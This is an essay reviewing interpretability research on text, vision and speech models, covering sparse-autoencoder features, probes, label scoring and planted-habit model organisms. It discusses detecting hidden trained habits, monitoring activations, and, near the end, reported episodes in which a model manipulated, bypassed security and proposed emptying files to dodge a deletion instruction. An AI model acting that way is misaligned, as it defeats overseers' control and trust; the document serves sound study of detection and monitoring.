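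Du and colleagues also found a small set of features that the trained model relied on for arithmetic. Removing them lowered its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 35.8% to 24.2%. But steering the original model by setting the same features to high values recovered only about 6 of the 34 points that training had added in that comparison. The features stayed active throughout the trained model's answer but faded in the original's. Removal and steering can therefore give different results, and a failed attempt at steering doesn't prove that a training stage left a feature unchanged.

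A fixed dictionary can track how strong a feature is, but not whether the feature's direction changes. This one also left more than half of the variance in the activations unexplained.

Results from vision-language models partly fit this picture. *ViSurf* (2025) found that reinforcement learning worked best on tasks close to what a model could already do, while supervised training worked better for unfamiliar knowledge. This finding is based on the models' answers, so it doesn't show what changed inside them.

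Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, studied whole layers instead of features. They compared checkpoints from three families of vision-language models and concluded that reinforcement learning improves reasoning mainly through the middle and late layers. When they copied those layers from the final model into the version before reinforcement learning, reasoning scores rose by 1 to 4 points in all three families.

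Other results in the same study make that conclusion doubtful. In one family, MMR1, copying only the early layers raised the reasoning score by 19 points. The researchers also repeated the reinforcement learning for another family with the late layers frozen. They report that this removed the gains, but the reasoning score still rose from 26 to 34, as it did in normal training. A score for connecting vision to reasoning rose from 21 to 27, compared with 29 in normal training. This suggests that training the other layers can produce much of the improvement.

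### The same habit taught in different ways

None of these studies can show whether a training method makes a model harder to interpret, because the models they compare also behave differently. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) largely removed that difference. A model organism is a model that researchers have given a known habit so they can test whether interpretability methods find it.

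The researchers trained 61 small text models, based on OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, to have one of three harmless habits: giving false advice about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. Six of the seven training methods added the habit after normal training. They used example conversations, documents that mentioned the habit indirectly, or pairs of answers in which the preferred answer showed it, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh method built the habit into the model's normal preference training, where examples of it made up roughly 2% of the data for two of the three habits.

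They then adjusted the amount of training and the learning rate until the models showed each habit about equally often. Otherwise, a habit might be easier to find just because it was stronger. In the OLMo models, for example, the false baking advice appeared in 23–31% of relevant answers, compared with 3% before training.

Researchers then used four methods to look for the habits by comparing each model with an earlier version. Activation oracles are language models trained to describe activations in words. Steering exaggerated whatever had changed by adding the average difference in activations to the model. The logit lens turned the difference into words, as did the Jacobian lens, a variant that corrects for changes between layers. For the oracles and steering, an AI investigator had to guess the habit.

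The researchers also made 96 distilled models, each by training a fresh model of the other architecture on answers from a model with the habit. The oracles' success rates varied widely.

| How the model acquired the habit | Habit identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training within the normal preference stage | 10.8% |
| Distillation from a model trained on example conversations | 28.9% |
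| Distillation from a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation from a model trained on preferences | 5.6% |

Steering gave a similar ranking for the habits built into normal training, but the logit lens gave a different one for Italian food. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with the oracles, it made the habit harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. Changing the order of the training data mattered much less than changing the method, though the researchers checked this for only one habit.

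This is the most direct evidence that how a model learns something can affect how easily researchers find it, even when the resulting behaviour is about equally strong. It doesn't show that the habit has a more complicated form inside the models where it is harder to find. For the baking habit, normal preference training used about 378,000 examples in OLMo, while adding the habit afterwards with preference pairs alone took 2,688. Comparing the model before and after the longer stage also picks up everything else it learned, and the habit may be hard to find among those changes.

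The distilled models suggest another explanation. Szablewski and colleagues point out that data written to teach a habit often has an unnatural style, which a student model trained on a teacher's ordinary answers wouldn't pick up. If so, some earlier successes in finding planted habits may have depended on traces left by artificial training data.

The study also tried SAEs on 12 of the Gemma models. With unrelated prompts, only one model had more relevant features than expected from noise, and by a small margin. With prompts about military subjects, all five submarine models exceeded that level. The SAE could therefore detect the habit, but only if the person choosing the prompts already knew which subject to test.

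### What applies to images and speech

Whatever kind of model they study, researchers need to match behaviour before comparing interpretability. They also benefit from having an earlier version of the model, since the detection methods generally did worse without one. The rankings of training methods probably don't transfer to other kinds of model, because they differed even between OLMo and Gemma, two text models of about the same size.

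A multimodal model also has more components where a behaviour can originate. If training changed the image encoder, a search limited to the language model's text tokens could miss the cause and find only its later effects.

The distillation result is the most relevant to current multimodal models, because many of them learn from captions and answers that other models wrote. But it doesn't show that replacing human labels with model-written ones makes a model harder to interpret. Szablewski and colleagues also used models to write or modify much of the data for direct training, and they had no comparison group trained on human-written examples. Their student models learned only from text, and mistakes inherited from a captioning model might leave different traces than habits of phrasing do.

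### A matching experiment for a multimodal model

A similar experiment on a vision-language model could answer this more directly. The model families that Li and colleagues studied would be suitable because their developers published the training recipes and checkpoints from several stages. The planted habit could be mentioning the weather whenever a photograph shows a lighthouse. In a second version, the typed word "lighthouse" would trigger the same habit, and the prompts would include a photograph without a lighthouse so that both versions have the same number of visual tokens.

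The researchers would teach each version in five ways:

- human-written answers within normal instruction tuning
- model-written answers to the same prompts, within the same stage
- answers from a teacher model that already has the habit
- reinforcement learning that rewards the habit
- human-written answers added after all other training

With three random seeds for each combination, this makes 30 models. Each method also needs a twin model trained in the same way but without the habit. Comparing a model with its twin, rather than with the previous checkpoint, would exclude most of the changes that the training stage ordinarily causes.

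Matching the strength of the habit requires a fairly large test. If two models both show it in a share $p$ of answers, the number of test photographs needed to measure the difference between them to within $\delta$, with 95% confidence, is about

$$n \approx 2p(1-p)\left(\frac{1.96}{\delta}\right)^2$$

For $p = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.03$, this is about 1,800 photographs per model. Szablewski and colleagues used 435 prompts, which gives a margin of about 6 points at the same rate. The researchers would also have to test whether a habit learned from photographs appears with the typed word, and whether one learned from the typed word appears with photographs. If the habit carries over, the two versions are no longer separate, and a method that works only on text might find both.

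Investigators who don't know the habit would then use the same tools to search each model, examining the visual tokens and text tokens separately. They would start with unrelated photographs, then repeat the search with a set that includes lighthouses. If they found the typed version much more often than the photographic one under every training method, that would support the view that images make models harder to interpret. If the difference disappeared once the photographs included lighthouses, the main problem would be choosing the right inputs. A difference between human-written and model-written answers, with the same trigger and strength, would show the effect of changing the labels.

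The researchers could freeze the image encoder in half of the models, which would require twice as many seeds. A lower success rate in the models whose encoder was trained would suggest that part of the behaviour had formed in the encoder. The researchers could test this by swapping encoders between a model and its twin.

For a speech model, the trigger could be a spoken word in one version and the same word typed in another. A third version could use a cheerful tone of voice, with identical transcripts for the cheerful and neutral recordings. The tone would have no typed counterpart, so the researchers would compare this version with the spoken-word version.

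## Judging whether an explanation is correct

When researchers deliberately train a habit into a model, they can check an explanation of it against what they planted. Ordinary models don't allow this check, so anyone who wants to rely on an explanation of one needs other evidence. Suppose a company receives a report that feature 812 in a model's image encoder stands for lighthouses and that the model uses it to recognize them. The report contains three claims: that the feature is part of the model, that "lighthouse" is the right name for it, and that it affects the model's answers.

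Each claim about a feature needs its own evidence. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies of sparse autoencoders, most of them on text models. They point out that a feature can be useful for controlling a model even when the account of how it works is wrong. They consider a few chosen examples that activate a feature to be weak evidence for its label. Correct predictions on unseen examples, with and without the concept, are stronger evidence, and tests that separate the feature from similar ones are stronger still.

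### Comparison with a simple baseline

The obvious way to test a claim that a feature detects something is to compare the feature with a plain probe trained on the original activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline came from a front page. They used only text models, mainly Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they trained a probe on the SAE features that differed most between the two classes, and five ordinary kinds of classifier on the original activations.

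They then chose a method for each task as a researcher might, by picking the one that did best on validation data, and scored it on separate test data. When they added SAE probes to the options, they ended up choosing them for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also didn't help on average when training examples were scarce, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong.

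SAEs are still useful, because a probe can only detect properties that someone has already thought of and labelled. But if the report claims only that feature 812 detects lighthouses, it should compare the feature with a plain probe trained on the same photographs.

Tests of steering also need a baseline. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test that used steering to control which language a text model wrote in. Adding an average difference between activations scored 84.5, and the SAE version scored 42.3. The two versions acted on different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap.

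It also helps to check whether the method gives convincing results on a model that has learned nothing. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe experiments in which sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on language models with random weights sometimes received label scores similar to those for trained models. A good average score can therefore come from patterns in the input that the model never had to learn.

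### Training again with another seed

SAE features can depend on the random seed, as they did in HuBERT's early layers. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed and paired up their features. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched it to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On Llama 3 8B, a text model, two SAEs with 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. On the much smaller Pythia 160M, the figure was 42%. Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the others.

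A feature can have a convincing label but no close match in another sparse autoencoder (SAE). One feature, for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, had a label score of 0.865, but its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10.

Heavily used features are much more stable. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained five SAEs on SigLIP 2. The average similarity between matched features was 0.16 for all 4,096 features but 0.92 for the 512 most active, which accounted for about 99% of total activation.

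Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found a similar pattern in GPT-2, a text model, with 96 SAEs. Features that nearly always reappeared across runs contributed most to rebuilding activations and predicting the next word. Those that rarely reappeared often responded to surface patterns such as fragments of words. But the unstable features as a group occupied a similar region of activation space in every run, so the SAEs seem to divide the same region in different ways. The claim that a model represents something about lighthouses could therefore still hold when an SAE is retrained with a new seed, even if feature 812 doesn't reappear.

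Feature stability also depends on the SAE's settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable when 64 could be active at a time, and almost none were when 256 could. Six statistics from a single training run predicted, with an AUC of 0.869, which features were stable, so a reader can ask for some indication of stability without a second SAE.

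Two features with similar directions may still respond to different parts of an image. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared what happens when each is removed. If removing a feature changes the image encoder's output by $\delta$, and removing its match from another SAE changes it by $\delta'$, the error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

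with both sums taken over a set of images. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. For example, a match whose effect has the right direction but half the size just passes.

| Encoder and layer | Features per SAE | Matched pairs that passed | Features that passed in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 58% |

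In each setting, none of the 3,200 pairs passed when the second SAE had random directions, so the passes are unlikely to be due to chance. But in layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with both similarities above 0.7 failed, so counting similar directions can overstate how well a result will carry over to another SAE.

Li measured the image encoder's output. A language model that reads this output might not use some of the differences, so the percentages for its answers could be higher or lower.

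### New images and voices

An explanation should also hold for inputs that weren't used to produce it. Li repeated the test on 500 new photographs, and the number of passing pairs barely changed (316, 1,045 and 1,783 out of 2,560, compared with 304, 1,057 and 1,790). This was a mild test, because the new photographs came from the same collection as the old ones.

Larger changes to the data cause more problems for probes. Kantamneni and colleagues tested their text probes on eight sets of altered examples, with changes such as switching the language or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The SAE probes often performed worse than plain ones. In a task that involved detecting the phrase "living room", one of the probe's eight SAE features responded to materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC on the altered sentences by 0.024.

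For feature 812, a good test set would include lighthouses at night, drawings of lighthouses, unfamiliar designs, and chimneys with red and white stripes. For a speech feature, it would include new speakers, accents, microphones and background noise. Each speaker's recordings should all be in either the training set or the test set, because otherwise a probe can succeed by recognizing the speaker. The experiment on removing vowels from Whisper and HuBERT used five people's voices, which is too few to show that its results apply to speakers in general.

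### Scores for automatic labels

Automatic labels usually come with a score for how well they predict where the feature is active. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) investigated how much these scores depend on the test rather than the feature. They varied the source of the text, the random draw of examples, the labelling model and the wording of the label, and compared the effects with those of changing the type of SAE. They tested only text models, Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B.

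They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation,

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance when the same feature is scored again. If the two are 0.01 and 0.03, the ICC is 0.25, which means that three-quarters of the variation comes from the test.

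One common score measures how well a model can use a feature's label to predict the feature's strength at every token. On Pythia, the random draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variance in this score, and the type of sparse autoencoder accounted for less than 7%. The intraclass correlation (ICC) across draws was about zero, so a high score on one draw gave no reason to expect a high score on the next. The most stable score, based on predicting which passages activate the feature, had an ICC across draws of only 0.18 on Pythia and 0.07 on Apertus. Rewording the label changed scores much less than drawing new examples did.

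The averages over all features looked steady even though, for most of the scores, the ten best features from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as chance would predict. The ten best-labelled features in a report may therefore have scored well mostly by luck. van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring with several draws and treating an ICC below 0.5 as poor. These results may not transfer exactly to images, but the same check is just as easy to run on photographs.

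The choice of score can also favour the wrong label. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron for pets is active on the dogs and the cat.

| Label | Share of active pictures that fit the label (recall) | Share of fitting pictures that are active (precision) | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
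| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Showing someone the images that activate a feature most and asking whether a label fits measures only recall, so "animal" looks as good as "pet" for a feature that responds to pets. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores on vision and text models to see whether they fell when a label became too broad or too narrow. Only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, overlap, and the area under the precision-recall curve. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) failed because it barely penalizes an overly broad label when the feature is rarely active, as most SAE features are.

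### Agreement between a judge and people

Many studies support their automatic judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. This percentage can be misleading when nearly all the labels are good, because a judge that approves everything would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose people and a model judge 200 labels for visual features.

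| | Judge approves | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People approve | 150 | 10 | 160 |
| People reject | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

They agree on 170 labels, so $p_o$ is 0.85. People approve 80% of the labels and the judge 85%, so by chance they would both approve 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68 of them and both reject 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03. This makes $p_e$ 0.71 and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.71}{1 - 0.71} \approx 0.48$$

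Although the judge agreed with people 85% of the time, it approved half of the labels that they rejected. In the LatentLens study, GPT-5 agreed with people about as often, but its kappa was higher (0.68) because chance agreement was lower.

Agreement can be much higher when the task is easier. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026), a judge compared models' answers about pictures with known correct answers. It agreed with 99.5% of 200 manual labels (kappa 0.96). In a separate audit, one of the study's authors accepted 99.2–100% of the judge's decisions for each model, but saw each decision before assessing it, which could have raised the acceptance rate. Feature names are harder to grade because there is usually no known correct answer.

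### When the judge can see the picture

Even if a judge agreed perfectly with people, that wouldn't show that the interpreted model uses what the label describes. If a person and a judge both see a bird in every example, they will agree on the label "bird", even though the feature may be responding to the branches.

*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* documents this error in models that write labels. For one feature, a model that saw the images that most activated it wrote "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms." The researchers then activated the same feature while the encoder processed a blank white image. When they asked the language model what it saw, it described a dense cluster of thin branches with small, dark berries.

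The researchers examined the 300 features for which the two methods differed most in how well their labels matched the active regions. In InternVL3, 125 features had a background label from steering but an animal label from the top images, even though a heatmap marked the active region. When the researchers hid everything outside that region, the number fell to 19. They chose these features because the methods disagreed on them, so the error is probably much rarer overall. But a judge who sees the same full pictures could easily approve the wrong labels, because the pictures do contain animals.

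To catch such errors, the judge should also see pictures of branches without birds and birds without branches, and predict which ones activate the feature. The researchers also tested labels by having an image generator draw what each one described, then checking whether the drawings activated the feature more than random photographs did. On this test, combining the two labelling methods helped. For Gemma 3, adding steering to the top images with heatmaps raised the AUC from 0.791 to 0.838. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that tests with generated images favour labels that are too narrow, so this test shouldn't be the only one.

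A labelling model should also be able to answer that it finds no pattern. For mixed sets of image crops and text, *Through the LENS* (2026) prompts the model to briefly summarise whatever pattern it can infer, even if the examples look like noise. Every component therefore gets a label, even if its examples have no real pattern.

### Changing the feature and predicting the result

Interventions avoid the judge's problem because they test the explanation on the interpreted model itself. Researchers should state the prediction before intervening. If feature 812 does what the report claims, removing it should make the model less likely to recognize lighthouses without affecting its answers about boats, and removing a random direction of the same size should have a much smaller effect.

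If a researcher replaces an activation $h$ with the SAE's edited reconstruction, the edit also removes everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, which can do damage of its own. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that keeps this remainder by adding only the change in the features to $h$, as in the experiment that changed Mars to Earth.

Even a clean edit that changes the answer can point to the wrong mechanism. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a case from text models in which an edit worked through a route the model didn't normally use. For example, suppose direction $u$ has a value of +1 for red lighthouses and −1 for green ones, but later layers ignore it. Direction $v$ would affect the answer, but its value is zero for both. The two directions have length 1 and are at right angles.

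A researcher tests the direction halfway between them, $d = (u+v)/\sqrt{2}$, by copying its value from the green photograph ($-u$) into the run with the red one ($u$):

$$h' = u + \big[(-u-u)\cdot d\big]\,d = u - (u+v) = -v$$

The answer now changes because $v$ has gone from 0 to −1. But neither photograph activated $v$ on its own, so the model must normally get the colour some other way, perhaps from the word "lighthouse". To rule this out, the researcher can check whether the edited activation resembles activations from real green lighthouses, and whether the later features named in the explanation respond as they do to those lighthouses.

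### What the explanation leaves out

Li's SAEs left between 4.5% and 10.5% of the variance in the encoders' activations unexplained. These figures are good, but they don't measure how much of the model's behaviour the SAEs miss, because a small part of an activation can determine an answer. A better test is to run the model with only the explained part of the activations and count how many answers stay the same.

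Averages can also hide rare failures. Suppose a feature for instructions hidden in a picture is active on one image in 10,000 and accounts for 5% of the variance on that image. It contributes about 0.0005% of the total variance, so an SAE could miss it with no visible change in its reconstruction score. Likewise, a circuit that explains 80% of behaviour on average might explain nearly all of it on common questions and almost none on a rare kind. The report on feature 812 should therefore list failures by type of image as well as an overall percentage.

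### What developers publish and what outsiders cannot check

Some developers now include evidence from inside the model in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic experimented with activation oracles and attribution graphs in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. Its April card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on the model's internals that covers monitoring activations during reinforcement learning and analysing overly aggressive actions.

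According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview card, the monitoring flagged transcripts in which features were unusually active and found episodes of manipulation and bypassed security. In one case, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active when the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them.

This is evidence about what a model does and writes. It doesn't show how the model represents a photograph or a voice, or whether the same features would respond to a spoken request. Anthropic's work on visual features in the Transformer Circuits Thread is more relevant, but it used drawings made of text. The most detailed evidence on photographs comes from open models such as Gemma 3. Outsiders can run every check described here on Gemma 3, but the results may not apply to a closed Gemini model.

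Outsiders cannot verify an explanation of a closed model's internals. Without the activations, they can't train a simple probe, retrain the sparse autoencoder with another seed, edit a feature or measure what remains unexplained. They also can't tell whether the published examples are typical, or how many searches failed before one succeeded. The exact version of the model matters too. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two forms with different safeguards.

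Outsiders can send the model new photographs and recordings and compare its answers with any predictions the developer has made. If the developer says that the model recognizes lighthouses by their shape, photographs of striped chimneys and plain white lighthouses would be a fair test. A wrong prediction would count against the explanation, but a correct one would not rule out other explanations.

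### Finding faults and giving assurances

Partial explanations can already help find faults, even if many of the leads they produce are wrong. If monitoring flags 200 transcripts and only 10 contain a real problem, people can still find those 10 by reading the flagged transcripts. Kantamneni and colleagues, whose own results were mostly negative, cite text-model studies in which SAEs helped remove bias from classifiers and revealed misaligned features in a model trained on human preferences. They also found that simpler methods could match SAEs at finding faulty data, so the case for searching a model's internals is stronger than the case for any one tool.

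Showing that a model is safe is much harder, because the claim covers inputs that nobody has tested. Paulo and Belrose describe the hope that researchers could list all of a model's features and then check, for example, that the model will never lie. Their results count against this, since each SAE trained from a new seed finds features that earlier ones missed. Gerasimov and colleagues built more stable SAEs by pooling features from many runs and keeping those that reappeared most often, with little loss in reconstruction. But this tends to drop rare features, and a dangerous behaviour might depend on one of them.

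Ordinary testing has limits too. If a model handles 3,000 random photographs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1% (with 95% confidence). Interpretability could improve on this if a search that found no problems inside the model were strong evidence that it had none.

That depends on how often the search misses a real fault. Activation oracles identified about 41% of the habits that researchers had planted in text models by direct training. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has such a fault, and that the method never raises a false alarm. After a search that finds nothing, the chance is

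$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.59}{0.10 \times 0.59 + 0.90} \approx 6\%$$

A search that finds no faults could support a developer's claim that a multimodal model is safe only if the search method had a far lower miss rate, measured on faults triggered by images and speech as well as text.
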